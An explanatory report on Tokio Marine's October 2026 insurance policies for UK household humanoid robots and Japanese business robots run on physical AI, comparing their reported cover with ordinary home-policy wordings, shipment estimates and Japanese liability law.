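# Tokio Marine's Insurance for Humanoid Robots (October 2026)

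## The two launches and the terms needed to follow them

In the last week of October 2026, two insurers in the Japanese group Tokio Marine launched policies for robots that act on their own. One policy is for households in the UK and covers domestic humanoid robots. A humanoid robot has a roughly human shape, moves on legs or wheels, and is designed to work in places made for people. The other policy is for businesses in Japan and covers robots that run on physical AI, meaning AI that senses its surroundings and controls a machine moving in the real world.

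Insurers have covered industrial robots for decades, mostly as factory machinery. A welding arm repeats a programmed path, usually behind a fence. A robot that decides for itself where to walk and what to pick up can break things or hurt people through a movement that neither its owner nor its maker chose, and it may be working unfenced in a kitchen or a hospital corridor. The two policies are early attempts to settle in advance who pays when that happens.

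### Two announcements, a day apart

The Japanese news came first, on 28 October, when the Asahi Shimbun and other Japanese media reported that Tokio Marine & Nichido, the group's property and casualty insurer in Japan, would start selling the business policy in November. 이 (2026) described these reports in *日서 ‘피지컬 AI 로봇 전용 보험’ 나온다…수리비·배상금 보장*, an article in the South Korean daily Segye Ilbo. The policy pays for repairs and for compensation to others, and the insurer hopes it will make companies less wary of adopting robots.

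The UK news followed the next morning, when O'Hanlon (2026) reported in *Tokio Marine launches humanoid robot coverage* that Tokio Marine HCC International (TMHCCI) and the broker Adrian Flux were launching what they describe as the UK's first household policy for domestic humanoid robots. About an hour later, Simms (2026), in *Top 100 Broker teams up with TMHCCI on first humanoid robot cover*, added the claim that this is the first policy in the world to protect the home as well as the robot.

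These claims to be first are true only if read narrowly. Chinese insurers were covering humanoid robots by 2025, so the UK policy is at most the first such policy for households.

The headlines are easy to mix up. O'Hanlon's refers to TMHCCI only as "Tokio Marine". A month later, Ziegler (2026), in *Japans größter Versicherer für Versicherung für KI-gesteuerte Roboter ein*, wrote for German readers about the robot policy of "Japan's largest insurer", which is Tokio Marine & Nichido. The two companies share a parent but sell different contracts to different customers under different law, so details of one policy may not apply to the other.

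### The companies

The parent company is Tokio Marine Holdings. Its president, Masahiro Koike, described the group's long-term plan in an interview with 大正谷 (2026), *損害保険トップに聞く 東京海上ホールディングス 小池昌洋社長｢『保険＋ソリューション』で次の10年へ｣*. The plan aims to double adjusted net profit between 2025 and 2035. The interview focuses on the group's plans to expand its overseas operations and the "solutions" it sells alongside insurance.

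Tokio Marine & Nichido is a very large Japanese insurer. Its presentation to Japan's economy ministry, 東京海上日動's *自動配送ロボットの安心・安全な普及に向けて* (2023), lists about 15 million personal and corporate customers, some 50,000 agencies, 240 claims offices and more than two million accidents handled a year. The presentation was about delivery robots, small wheeled machines that carry parcels along pavements. The company had already taken part in trials of them and was working out how to insure them, so its 2026 policy builds on several years of thinking about machines that move among the public.

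TMHCCI is the international arm of Tokio Marine HCC, an American insurer of specialist risks that Tokio Marine bought in 2015. TMHCCI is the underwriter of the UK policy, the company that carries the risk and pays the claims. Adrian Flux is the broker, which arranges the policy and sells it as part of its home insurance range, according to Beinsure's *Tokio Marine HCC launches first humanoid robot home insurance* (2026).

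Insurance Times reported on an earlier Adrian Flux product, a personal policy for driverless cars, which the broker also presented as the first in the UK and possibly in the world. Its general manager, Gerry Bucke, said then that the aim was to help with the question of "who is liable?". Simms quotes the partners giving nearly the same aim for robots at the 2026 launch, "to provide clarity on who is responsible". Being early is clearly part of how Adrian Flux sells its products, which is a reason to read the word "first" as marketing but doesn't count against the policy.

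### One accident and six insurance terms

Suppose a household's robot drops a frying pan in the kitchen while a neighbour is visiting. The pan breaks two of the neighbour's toes, and the robot's hand cracks against the worktop. The sums that follow are invented.

Repairing the hand costs £3,000. The robot belongs to the household, so the repair falls under own-damage cover, the part of a policy that pays for loss of or damage to the policyholder's own property. The household pays the first part of the cost, called the excess. If the excess is £250, the insurer pays £2,750.

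The neighbour, whose toes are broken, misses work and asks for £8,000. The household turns to its liability cover, which pays only compensation that the policyholder legally owes to someone else. Own-damage cover, by contrast, pays for a cracked robot hand more or less whoever was to blame. A court might well decide that the gripper's design was at fault and that the neighbour should claim from the manufacturer, in which case the household's insurer may have no compensation to pay.

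The limit is the most the insurer will pay. If the liability limit were £1 million and a much worse accident led to an award of £1.2 million, the household would have to pay the remaining £200,000. An exclusion is a clause that removes a stated kind of loss from the cover. If the grip failed because of a bad software update, and the policy excluded losses from software, the insurer would pay nothing for the hand instead of £2,750. The premium is the price the household pays for the policy, usually for a year at a time.

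The invented figures can be compared with those from a real policy. *Insurance policy for humanoid robots* (2025) describes how a business incubator at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, in China's Hubei province, insured two 60-kilogram humanoids in November 2025. The premium was about 5,000 yuan ($707) per robot, and the limit was 500,000 yuan for damage within one year. If that limit applies to each robot, the premium is one percent of it. Leaving aside expenses, the insurer would then break even if one robot in a hundred caused a 500,000-yuan loss each year, or if one in ten caused a 50,000-yuan loss. The incubator planned to share its robots among the university and smaller firms, with frequent testing and therefore frequent falls, so the price can't be assumed to apply to a robot that folds laundry in Britain.

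### What a home humanoid can do

The main argument for giving a robot a human shape is that stairs, door handles and cupboards fit the human body. A humanoid can still have wheels instead of legs. *Japan desperately wants 10 million AI robots by 2040* (Udinmwen, 2026) shows one such robot, the D1, carrying dishes on a tray during a trial at a hospital in Nagoya.

The humanoid robots mentioned most often for homes are NEO, from 1X, and Figure 03, from Figure. Figure has given its robot a softer exterior and extra battery protection for working close to people. The newest machines use a vision-language-action model, which Dedezade (2026) explains in *By 2030, robots won't just clean your floors*. This software turns a camera image and an instruction in ordinary words into movements. Nobody has to write out the steps for unloading a particular dishwasher, so the robot can be useful in a kitchen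 it has never seen, but its owner also cannot list beforehand everything it might do there.

The robots' abilities are still modest. A headline in Fortune's *Home robots*, from February 2026, describes a $20,000 humanoid that unloads the dishwasher and waters the plants, but warns that "it still needs help". When 1X opened orders for NEO, it said an owner could have one of its staff steer the robot remotely through chores it had not yet learned. This is awkward for an insurer, because a company employee in another building may be controlling the robot when it drops a pan.

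Athletic feats are a poor guide to how well a robot will work in a home, where it needs little speed but a lot of skill at stopping. Insurance Thought Leadership's *I'm Still a No on Humanoid Robots* describes a humanoid that ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds in August 2026, faster than Usain Bolt's record of 9.58. It then hit the padding at the end of the track, reeled backwards, fell and snapped in the middle, throwing off sparks.

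Beinsure reported that early consumer models were open for pre-order in the United States at about $20,000 and that domestic robots should reach UK households from 2027. Both details fit 1X's October 2025 announcement of NEO, which gave a price of $20,000, first deliveries in the United States in 2026, and other countries from 2027. 1X said the robot weighs about 30 kilograms. That is half the weight of the Hubei machines, but roughly the weight of a nine-year-old child and enough to hurt someone if the robot topples.

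Dates in this business tend to slip, or at least to differ by country. *Humanoid robots and the law*, guidance from the UK law firm Hill Dickinson, puts the arrival of humanoids in homes in 2026. If Beinsure's date is right, the UK household policy went on sale before many of the robots it covers had reached British homes.

### How many humanoid robots there are

Morgan Stanley estimates that the market for humanoid robots will reach $5 trillion a year by 2050, a figure repeated in Insurance Journal's *China Sends Robots Into the World to Learn How to Be Human* (2026). The current market is much smaller, and estimates of its size differ by a factor of about two.

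ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists three of the shipment counts for the first half of 2026 and treats the exact number as unknown. IDC's count appeared later, in TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026). The highest count comes from an industry report by the China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100. Tao and Zhang (2026) covered that report in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* on the day it was released at a robot conference in Beijing.

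| Who counted | Robots shipped, January to June 2026 | Whose shipments | World total this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | World | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint Research | more than 22,000 | World | more than 22,000 |
| IDC | more than 19,000 | China (77.9% of the world) | about 24,400 |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | more than 30,000 | Chinese makers | more than 30,000 |
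| Committee of 100 | more than 40,000 | China (97% of the world) | about 41,200 |

The three market research firms give totals between 19,000 and 25,000 for the whole world, while the two Chinese industry bodies give totals of 30,000 or more for China alone. An industry body has some interest in reporting a large number, especially at its own trade event, but it may also hear about small makers and direct sales that an outside analyst misses.

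Different definitions probably explain much of the gap. A count that includes wheeled machines like the D1 will be higher than one limited to robots with legs. Counts may also differ on whether to include small models for classrooms and stage shows, or partial machines such as the "humanoid arm" that stocks a shelf with crisps in Insurance Journal's account of a site near Beijing. "Shipped" is also ambiguous, because a robot sent from the factory to a distributor's warehouse is not yet in use. Garlick's *Insurance wordings weren't built for robots that think for themselves* cites Reuters for the same 40,000 but describes China as "delivering" them.

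On 11 August, TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) put Chinese makers' share of the market at more than 97 percent. Beinsure attaches the same share to the total of 19,100. Nine days after TechNode's report, the Committee of 100 paired 97 percent with a Chinese figure of more than 40,000. Two independent counts could agree on the share while differing twofold on the number, but the committee may also have borrowed the share from the earlier count, in which case its two figures come from different counts.

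IDC's 77.9 percent may not contradict the other figures. If IDC counted robots by the country that received them, while the others counted by the maker's nationality, Chinese companies could build nearly all the world's humanoids and still send a fifth of them abroad.

Beinsure also mentions a possible 60,000 shipments for the whole of 2026. That forecast makes sense only on the lower first-half counts. Shipments would have to more than double in the second half if the first-half total was 19,100, but they would have to fall by more than half if it was 41,200, even though the industry is widely described as booming.

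An insurer needs to know how many robots are in use to calculate an accident rate. Forty injuries in a year among 20,000 robots would be one for every 500 machines. The same forty among 40,000 would be one for every 1,000, and the fair price for covering injuries to people would be half as high per robot. The totals also don't describe the risk that TMHCCI has taken on. Insurance Journal reports that China is sending thousands of humanoids to logistics hubs and battery factories. A robot on a factory floor meets trained staff far more often than it meets a toddler or a dog.

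## The UK household policy for humanoid robots

Simms lists four parts of the household policy from TMHCCI and Adrian Flux. It covers damage to the robot or theft of it, sudden damage that the robot does to the home or belongings, the owner's liability if the robot injures someone or damages their property, and emergency help when it malfunctions. Most British households already have home insurance that might seem to cover some of this. The value of the new policy therefore depends on how an ordinary home policy would treat a robot under clauses written with lawnmowers and computer viruses in mind.

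### The four parts of the cover

The first part is own-damage cover. If a thief takes the robot or an accident damages it, the insurer pays the household for a replacement or a repair. Beinsure describes the damage as accidental, which in insurance usually means a single unexpected event. A fall down the stairs would count, but a knee joint that wears out after two years of climbing them would not. A hacker who takes control of a robot and walks it to a waiting van has stolen it by any ordinary standard, but an insurer that excludes losses from hacking might still refuse the claim. It is unclear from the reported terms whether this policy would cover such a theft.

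The second part also pays the household, this time for damage the robot causes, but only if the damage is "sudden". A robot that drops a casserole dish on the hob does sudden damage, but one whose wheels wear a track in the hall carpet over a year does not. The cover is still fairly generous, since home insurers commonly refuse to pay for damage that policyholders' own pets do to furniture.

The third part, the liability cover, pays someone outside the household, such as a visitor with a broken wrist or a neighbour with a broken window, but only if the owner legally owes them compensation.

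The fourth part is more a service than a payment. It provides "emergency recovery or safe disablement" after a sudden or unforeseen malfunction, even if nothing is broken and nobody is hurt. For example, a robot might freeze halfway up the stairs and be too heavy for its owner to lift safely, or it might keep swinging an arm after being told to stop. Presumably the insurer sends an engineer and pays them directly, as a breakdown service does for a stranded car. The description mentions rescuing the robot and making it safe, but not repairing the fault, so the owner may still need the manufacturer's warranty to replace a burned-out motor.

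### How it is sold, and the missing terms

Adrian Flux sells the cover within its home insurance range, but it is not clear whether a household can add it to another insurer's home policy or must move its whole home insurance to the broker. This matters because home policies tend not to pay for losses that a second policy also covers. If the house and the robot had different insurers, each could say the other should pay. Having one insurer for both would avoid that dispute.

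A search in early December 2026 found neither the policy wording nor the companies' joint announcement. It also found no figures for the limits, excess or premium, and no list of exclusions or eligible robots. Without a list of eligible robots, it is unclear which humanoids the policy covers. Mondaq gives the price of Unitree's R1, an entry-level humanoid, as $4,900, about a quarter of NEO's, and an insurer might accept one and decline the other. To define "humanoid", an insurer would also have to decide whether a machine with arms and a head but wheels instead of legs qualifies.

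No condition about software updates was found either. An insurer could require the owner to install each update promptly, as some cyber policies do for business computers. That would be reasonable for a security fix, but an update can also introduce a fault that makes a robot fall, and an owner who has read about such a fault might sensibly wait a week. Without the policy wording, nobody outside the two companies can tell whether the owner would lose cover by waiting.

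A contract between a household and its insurer cannot make a manufacturer or an owner legally responsible for an injury, so the companies' stated aim of making clear who is responsible can't be taken literally. The policy can, however, spare the household from having to argue about responsibility itself. Home insurers usually reserve the right to defend a claim in the policyholder's name and, once they have paid, to pursue anyone else who was at fault. If the robot policy works the same way, the owner only has to contact TMHCCI, and its lawyers argue with the robot's maker.

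### Two ordinary home policies

Garlick reports that British brokers already have to work out which policy applies when an autonomous machine causes a loss. Two home insurance wordings show how hard that can be. Both come from the same insurer, HCC International Insurance Company plc, which trades as Tokio Marine HCC, so they are a fair guide to the cover the group's UK customers have without the robot policy.

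Adrian Flux's *Home Insurance* (August 2020), which has the same broker as the robot policy, is the closer comparison. Its terms may have changed since then. The other comparison is MDSCO's *Midas Crown Home Insurance Policy Wording*, which appears to date from December 2025. MDSCO is a Belfast firm that issues policies on the insurer's behalf.

Both policies divide a home into buildings and contents. Buildings are the structure and its permanent fixtures, such as a banister. Contents are roughly what the household would take along if it moved. A robot would count as contents, if it fits either category.

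A humanoid robot appears to qualify easily as contents. Adrian Flux's definition of contents begins with "household goods", and MDSCO's with household goods and personal property. Both also include things the policyholder doesn't own but is legally responsible for, which helps anyone who rents a robot. 1X rents them out for $499 a month, according to Mondaq. A renter would have to claim for damage to the robot under contents, because the liability sections of both policies exclude damage to property in the policyholder's care.

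The exclusions from contents make cover less certain. Adrian Flux excludes "electrically-, mechanically- or power-assisted vehicles", with exceptions for gardening equipment and wheelchairs. In everyday English a vehicle carries people or goods, so a two-legged robot that folds towels is hardly a vehicle. But the exception for gardening equipment suggests that the drafters thought a lawnmower might otherwise count, even though a lawnmower need not carry anybody. A wheeled humanoid that carries plates to the table on a tray is closer to being a vehicle. MDSCO uses the narrower phrase "motor vehicles", which strengthens the owner's position, but it also excludes "pedestrian controlled models or toys", which could include a small humanoid that its owner steers with a handset.

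Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, if a term in a consumer contract could have different meanings, the one most favourable to the consumer prevails. An owner would therefore probably win the argument that a walking robot is not a vehicle. But the owner would have to argue this after an accident, possibly before the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and insurers.

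Both policies cover damage to the home from a collision with a vehicle. If an insurer argued that the robot was a vehicle to avoid paying for the robot itself, it would therefore weaken its case for refusing to pay for damage caused by the robot walking into a wall.

### Limits on a single item

A £15,000 robot may well be the most expensive movable object in the house, so limits on single items matter, and the two policies set very different ones.

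MDSCO pays at most £10,000 for any one item, or 20 percent of the household's total contents cover if that is less. A household with £40,000 of cover could get at most £8,000 for a stolen £15,000 robot, and would need at least £50,000 of cover to get the full £10,000. The R1 would fall under both limits, but NEO, at around £15,000, would exceed them.

Adrian Flux's policy has a £3,000 limit for single valuables, but it defines valuables as jewellery, watches, furs, cameras, works of art and similar items. A robot is none of these, so it is covered up to the full contents sum insured, except for theft from a garage or outbuilding, where the limit is £5,000. If a burglar took the robot while it was charging in the garage overnight, the owner would lose two thirds of its value.

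Under-insurance is a less visible problem. Suppose a household has £45,000 of contents, insured for that amount, and then buys a £15,000 robot without telling the insurer. The contents are now worth £60,000, so the policy covers only three quarters of their value. Under Adrian Flux's terms, the insurer then pays only three quarters of any contents claim, even one that has nothing to do with the robot. If a burst pipe ruined £4,000 of carpets and furniture, the insurer would pay £3,000, less the excess. The policy extends to new purchases, but only up to £3,000, and only if the household reports them within 21 days and pays any extra premium.

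### Accidents, breakdowns and software

Standard contents insurance covers a list of causes such as fire, flood, storm and theft, but not a robot falling over. To cover that kind of accident, an Adrian Flux customer generally needs the optional accidental damage section, which has an excess of £150. Standard cover does include accidents to televisions and computer equipment, and an owner could try to argue that the robot counts as computer equipment.

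MDSCO's standard contents cover includes accidental damage to any machinery in the home that contains a data processing chip, which plainly describes a robot. It excludes items meant to be portable, but a 30-kilogram machine that walks on its own is not portable in the usual sense. Cover for falls is less clear, because the policy defines accidental damage as the result of an unexpected external force. If a robot misjudges a step and hits the floor, the owner could argue that the impact was an external force, and the insurer could argue that the robot's own mistake caused the damage.

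Even the optional section of the Adrian Flux policy does not pay for damage to "any powered machine while it is being used as a tool" if the damage arises directly from that use. The drafters presumably had power tools such as electric drills in mind, but the exclusion leaves a gap in cover for robots, because a household buys a robot to do chores and most of its accidents will happen while it is doing them. The section also excludes damage from faulty design and from using an item in a way that differs from the manufacturer's instructions. The second of these exclusions might apply to an owner who has ignored an update that the manufacturer told customers to install.

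The exclusion for "mechanical or electrical breakdown" is more serious. People don't expect home insurance to repair a worn-out washing machine, but in the Adrian Flux policy this is a general exclusion, so it applies to legal liability and injury as well as damage to property. If a motor in the robot's knee fails and the robot falls onto a guest, the guest's injury arises from a mechanical breakdown. On the plain words of the policy, the insurer owes nothing, even if a court orders the owner to pay. MDSCO's optional accidental damage cover for buildings has a similar exclusion, so it might not pay to repair a wall that the robot dented in the same fall.

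The cyber exclusion is the broadest in Adrian Flux's policy. The policy does not pay for loss, damage or liability that comes, deliberately or accidentally, from "the use of or inability to use any application, software, or programme". A humanoid robot needs software to move, so the clause, read literally, excludes almost everything a robot might do wrong, even when no hacker or virus is involved.

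Under the clause, the policy still pays for the resulting physical loss or damage if the use of software leads to a fire, an explosion, an escape of water or a theft. If a robot leaves a tea towel on a lit hob and burns the kitchen, the damage is therefore covered. The policy may not pay if the robot drops a pan and cracks the hob's ceramic glass, although it would if a person had dropped the pan. Because the exception applies only to physical loss or damage, the owner's liability for a fire that spread next door might stay excluded.

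It is doubtful that an insurer would apply the clause that broadly, or that a court would allow it. The heading is "Cyber", and the next items on the list are computer viruses and hoaxes, which suggests that the drafters were worried about malicious code and crashed systems. A judge might also decide that the dropped pan caused the cracked hob, and that the software was too far back in the chain of events to count as the cause. Although these are decent arguments, the clause expressly covers accidental causes, and an insurer facing a large injury claim would have good reason to test it.

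MDSCO's policy also has a cyber and data exclusion, and its cover for chip-operated machinery comes with a note pointing to it.

### Who can claim for an injury

Both home policies insure liability up to £2 million for one event. Adrian Flux's adds legal costs on top of that sum, while MDSCO's includes them in it. Both exclude liability from owning or using vehicles, so whether a robot counts as a vehicle matters here too. If it does, the owner would lose at most £15,000 over a broken robot, but could owe a visitor with a serious head injury many times that.

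Neither ordinary policy's liability section covers injuries to the policyholder's own family. This exclusion is normal in home insurance, because insurers don't want to pay for one member of a household to sue another. But children who live with the robot will spend far more time near it than any visitor, so they are the people it is most likely to hurt. The reported description of the robot policy mentions injury to "someone", but that probably doesn't include the owner's children, since covering them would be very unusual. A cleaner or nanny employed by the household is better protected, because both ordinary policies separately insure accidents to domestic staff, up to £5 million.

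### What the robot policy has to change

The new policy pays for an engineer to disable a robot that won't stop, which neither of the two ordinary policies does. The ordinary policies offer some cover for the other three parts, but only if several doubtful readings of their wording all favour the owner. A policy that names the robot as insured property, and damage and injury by the robot as insured events, should remove most of that doubt.

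The new policy will cover what a robot does only if the drafters also dealt with the general exclusions. Adrian Flux's cyber clause applies to the whole contract. If TMHCCI added a robot section to a home policy and left that clause in place, the insurer would be promising to pay for what a software-driven machine does while excluding losses from the use of software. The companies are unlikely to have overlooked this, but narrowing the clause is difficult because an insurer has good reason to fear a bad update that makes thousands of robots fall over at once. The new wording might cover an ordinary misstep and still exclude hacking or a faulty update, so a buyer should check the cyber clause before considering the price.

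### A fall on the stairs

In this example, in which all the sums are invented, a household has told its insurer about its £15,000 humanoid robot. The robot is carrying laundry downstairs when the stair carpet slips under its foot. It falls, breaks its arm, cracks the banister and knocks over a visitor, who breaks a wrist. It then lies twitching across the stairs until an engineer comes to shut it down. The costs are £4,000 for the arm, £900 for the banister, £12,000 for the visitor and £300 for the engineer, a total of £17,200.

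The household has the Adrian Flux home policy with optional accidental damage cover for buildings and contents. The table shows what that policy would pay if every doubtful clause were interpreted in the household's favour, and what it would pay if the insurer successfully relied on the cyber exclusion. The last column shows the likely result under the new robot policy.

| Loss | Home policy, read generously | Home policy, cyber exclusion applied | Robot policy |
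|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's arm, £4,000 | £3,850 | Nothing | Covered, less an unknown excess |
| Banister, £900 | £750 | Nothing | Covered, less an unknown excess |
| Visitor's wrist, £12,000 | £12,000, if the owner is liable | Nothing | Covered up to an unknown limit, if the owner is liable |
| Engineer, £300 | Nothing | Nothing | Covered, if this counts as a malfunction |
| Total | £16,600 | Nothing | Unknown |

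On the generous reading, the household pays only £600 for two £150 excesses and the engineer's bill. For that reading to hold, the household has to establish that the robot is not a vehicle, that carrying laundry is not use "as a tool", and that the slipping carpet, not the software, caused the fall. It would lose only the cover for the arm if it failed on the tool point, but all cover if it failed on the cyber point of whether the software caused the fall, including cover for the £12,000 due if a court holds the owner liable for the wrist.

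If the insurer instead proved that the robot was a vehicle, the policy would no longer cover the arm or the wrist. It would still cover the banister, because being hit by a vehicle is one of the standard insured events for buildings. The excess is £100, so the household would collect £800. It would be £50 better off on the banister and £15,850 worse off on the rest.

The MDSCO policy covers the arm as chip-operated machinery, and £4,000 is well below the single-item limit. The banister again needs optional cover. The policy has the small advantage of deducting only one excess when an accident affects several sections. If the fall had destroyed the robot, the single-item limit would have left a household with £40,000 of contents cover with £8,000 towards a £15,000 replacement, and it would have had to pay the other £7,000 itself.

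The robot policy looks much better for this accident, since each loss matches one of its four parts. Cover for the engineer is the least certain, because a robot that trips on a loose carpet has not malfunctioned, though it probably has if it keeps twitching afterwards. The amounts are unknown for all four parts. An excess of £1,000 would leave the household worse off than under the generous reading of its old home policy, and a low limit on the robot itself could repeat MDSCO's problem.

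Suppose instead that the carpet was firmly in place and a motor in the robot's knee failed. Adrian Flux's home policy excludes breakdown throughout, so the household would probably collect nothing for the arm, the banister or the wrist, regardless of any dispute about software. The robot policy ought to be more useful here, because it expressly provides for malfunctions, at least to the extent of sending an engineer. It would be strange for an insurer to rescue a robot after a malfunction but refuse to pay for the banister that the same malfunction broke, though the reported terms do not rule that out. The failed motor, as distinct from the arm that broke in the fall, may well remain a matter for the manufacturer.

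## The Japanese policy for businesses that use AI-controlled robots

Tokio Marine & Nichido's policy covers a wider class of machine than the UK household policy, which covers only humanoids. According to 이, it is for physical AI robots that can move around by themselves, and it pays compensation when a malfunction harms someone else. Sales were due to start in November, and by the 28th Ziegler was describing the policy as one the insurer already offers.

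Searches in early December 2026 did not find the insurer's own release or the Asahi Shimbun article that 이 relied on. They also found no information on the policy's premium, limit, excess, sales target or any added service. The list of benefits may be incomplete, because 이 ends it with a Korean word that can mean "and so on" or simply mark the end of a list.

### Which robots qualify

The requirement that a robot can move around by itself probably excludes a welding arm bolted to a factory floor, even if AI controls it. A warehouse cart that plans its own route should qualify. It is less clear whether the policy covers a robot that normally navigates by itself while a remote operator is controlling it, as often happens when a delivery robot meets something unexpected.

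The available reports don't name humanoids, but they almost certainly fall within the class. Daiwa Institute of Research's *Humanoid Robots Attracting Attention with Advances in Physical AI* (2025) treats humanoids as a form of physical AI that attracts particular attention. The Japanese government groups these robots similarly. Its plan for the industry, *AIロボティクス戦略* (2026), covers robots that move on two legs, four legs or a wheeled base, and leaves self-driving cars and drones to other government policies.

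Businesses that qualify for the policy may pay different prices. A wheeled cart that loses power usually just stops, but a two-legged robot may fall on someone nearby. An insurer would have good reason to charge more for the two-legged robot or to ask where it will work.

Some of these robots already work among the public. In one trial, a physical AI robot served drinks and collected the empty containers on a street in Tokyo's Otemachi business district, according to *RLWRLD（リアルワールド）のフィジカルAIロボットが飲料提供、空容器を回収 大手町仲通りにて「まちまるごと実証実験by TMIP」第4弾を実施* (2026), an announcement from the property company Mitsubishi Estate (三菱地所).

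### Why the insurer wants companies to buy robots

The stated aim is to reduce the burden on companies that adopt robots. A company that buys a robot can't know in advance what its accidents will cost. As an example with invented figures, suppose a small care home thinks there is a 1 percent chance each year that its robot will injure someone badly enough to lead to a ¥30 million award. The average cost is ¥300,000 a year, but a single award could close the home. Its managers might sensibly pay ¥400,000 a year for insurance to avoid that risk, even though the premium is more than the average loss.

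Care homes are a good example. ITmedia (2026) reported in November that the care industry faced a severe labour shortage as Japan aged, and described human-shaped assistant robots among the technologies meant to ease it. The government gives the same reason for its robot strategy, which ministries adopted on 26 March 2026 and revised on 27 May. It wants about 10 million AI robots at work in Japan by 2040, or roughly one for every eleven people on the official population projection for that year. Starting from almost none, Japan would have to add an average of about 700,000 robots a year.

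The figure of 10 million robots seems to be a late addition. In its overview of the March version, the government said it aimed to put robots to work ahead of other countries but didn't say how many. The revised text ties the figure to targets in 18 fields, including shipbuilding, farming, nursing care, policing and defence.

A one-page summary of the government's measures lists the first tasks for robots: inspection and carrying (both indoors and outdoors), cleaning, loading and stacking goods, handling objects, and welding, painting or machining. Under the strategy, delicate work with fingers comes later. Housework is outside the 18 fields, though the government hopes robots will spread to it. An insurance policy for businesses therefore suits the Japanese plan better than one for households would.

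The government also describes a vicious circle that has held the industry back. Manufacturers don't invest in mass production because they expect too few orders, and orders stay low because robots are expensive without mass production. Insurance makes buyers less afraid to purchase a robot, but it doesn't lower the price, and the premium adds to the running costs.

When robot companies met Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi on 12 November, they asked for several years of support for adoption, and for support for Japanese-made robots from development through to mass production (日本時事新聞, 2026). Takaichi told the responsible minister to reflect their requests in a growth plan due by the end of the year. Fear of accidents is probably one of several obstacles to adoption, and it may not be the largest.

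Tokio Marine & Nichido could profit from entering the robot insurance market early. If Japan reached 10 million robots and each brought in only ¥10,000 a year in premiums, the market would be worth ¥100 billion a year. An early seller would also have years of claims records that later competitors lacked.

### How the insurer approached delivery robots

Tokio Marine's experience with robots in public places goes back at least to a trial in Tamano, Okayama Prefecture, which a local newspaper covered in December 2020. A delivery robot called LogieeS travelled on public roads while people monitored and operated it remotely. The insurer's role was to develop new insurance and advise on preventing trouble and handling emergencies.

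On 24 February 2023, Tokio Marine (東京海上日動) presented the approach it had developed through such work to an economy ministry panel. The company divided its service into three stages: prevention before the robot sets out, payment after an accident, and improvement afterwards.

The prevention stage is consulting work. A sister company, Tokio Marine dR, helps the operator to draw up a safe operating plan. The presentation gives a clearer picture of how the group assesses risk in its account of a free checklist for industrial drones and flying cars. The insurer and Mitsubishi Research Institute ran the expert group that wrote it. The group started from SORA, a European method of assessing the risk of drone flights, and tried to make it easier for businesses to use. The checklist takes an operator through five subjects:

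1. The operator's safety management, which needs checking at regular intervals.
2. Harm on the ground if the aircraft, a part of it or its load falls.
3. Collisions in the air with other aircraft.
4. Harm to other people's rights, including their privacy.
5. The operator's own losses.

Most of the checklist also applies to robots on the ground, though it was not written for them. For a humanoid in a hospital, the second subject covers the people it could fall on, and the third covers what else moves along the corridor, such as beds and wheelchairs. The fourth applies because the robot's cameras may record patients. The fifth includes the cost of finding staff to carry meals when the robot stops working.

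The payment stage is the insurance, which the company offered as a package to businesses that deliver other people's goods. It covers the robot if, for example, it is damaged in a collision with a signboard, tipped over by a passer-by as a prank, stranded and damaged by snow, or stolen. The liability part pays compensation and legal costs if, for example, the robot injures a pedestrian or runs into a shop's shelves and breaks the stock. If someone hacks the remote-control system and the robot stops, the insurance pays to investigate the cause.

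The package also covers the goods on board. A worker may drop a parcel while loading it, the robot may hit a bicycle and overturn, or a collision with a sign may break the robot's refrigeration and leave the food inside too warm to sell. For an extra premium, the operator could insure the cost of renting a replacement robot, or of sending substitute goods after an accident or a delivery to the wrong address.

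In the improvement stage, the insurer suggests changes to how the operator prevents accidents and responds to emergencies. This also helps the insurer, since a business that moves its route away from a busy school gate will probably make fewer claims. The insurer told the panel that it was still considering parts of the plan and would arrange the actual cover case by case.

All the company's examples of damage to the robot itself involve something outside it, such as a sign, snow or a thief. Its definition requires a sudden and unforeseen accident, so it is doubtful that the cover would pay for a motor that simply failed. In 이's account of the 2026 policy, a malfunction causes the harm to other people. That better describes the worry about AI-controlled robots, though "malfunction" may be a journalist's summary rather than a contract term.

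### Why motor insurance no longer fitted

Until 2023, Japanese traffic law put delivery robots in classes such as motorised bicycles, so motor insurance could cover the trials. From 1 April 2023, an amended law allowed remotely operated robots to provide services on public roads, including pavements, at up to 6 kilometres an hour and under rules much like those for pedestrians. After the change, their operators needed a different kind of insurance policy.

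Aioi Nissay Dowa and ZMP gave this as the reason for the plan they announced on 16 May 2023. Aioi Nissay Dowa is an insurer in the rival MS&AD group, and ZMP makes self-driving robots, including some that carry people. The plan combines existing kinds of insurance. Liability insurance for facility owners and managers covers harm to others, movable property insurance covers the robot, and personal accident insurance covers anyone hurt while riding it.

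Aioi Nissay Dowa then added two clauses for robots. One covers transporting a damaged robot to a workshop and back to where the operator keeps it, up to 10 percent of the sum insured. The limit for a robot insured for ¥3 million would be ¥300,000, which could matter to an operator on a remote island. The other clause covers victims' losses when the operator turns out not to be liable, which makes sense only because of how Japanese law divides responsibility.

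The two companies offered the plan together with ROBO-HI, ZMP's system for managing robots remotely, so the buyer of a ZMP robot could arrange the machine, the software and the insurance at once. Aioi Nissay Dowa also said it would analyse data from the robots' journeys to develop new cover and new ways of setting premiums.

### The user and the maker in Japanese law

Japan has no special liability law for robots, so an injured person must rely on general rules. Under Article 709 of the Civil Code, a business must pay for harm it causes intentionally or by negligence, and the injured person normally has to prove this. Article 715 makes employers pay for their employees' mistakes at work, which would include a remote operator steering a robot into a pushchair. Under the much stricter law on cars, whoever runs a car is almost automatically liable for injuries, but a delivery robot under the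 pedestrian-like rules appears to fall outside that law.

The maker's responsibility comes mainly from the Product Liability Act, in force since 1995. A manufacturer must pay for injury or damage caused by a defect in its product, even if it was not negligent. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people can ordinarily expect of it. The Act also treats a company that imports a robot to sell in Japan as its manufacturer. This matters because Chinese firms make most of the world's humanoids, and someone injured by one in Japan can claim from the importer instead of having to sue in China.

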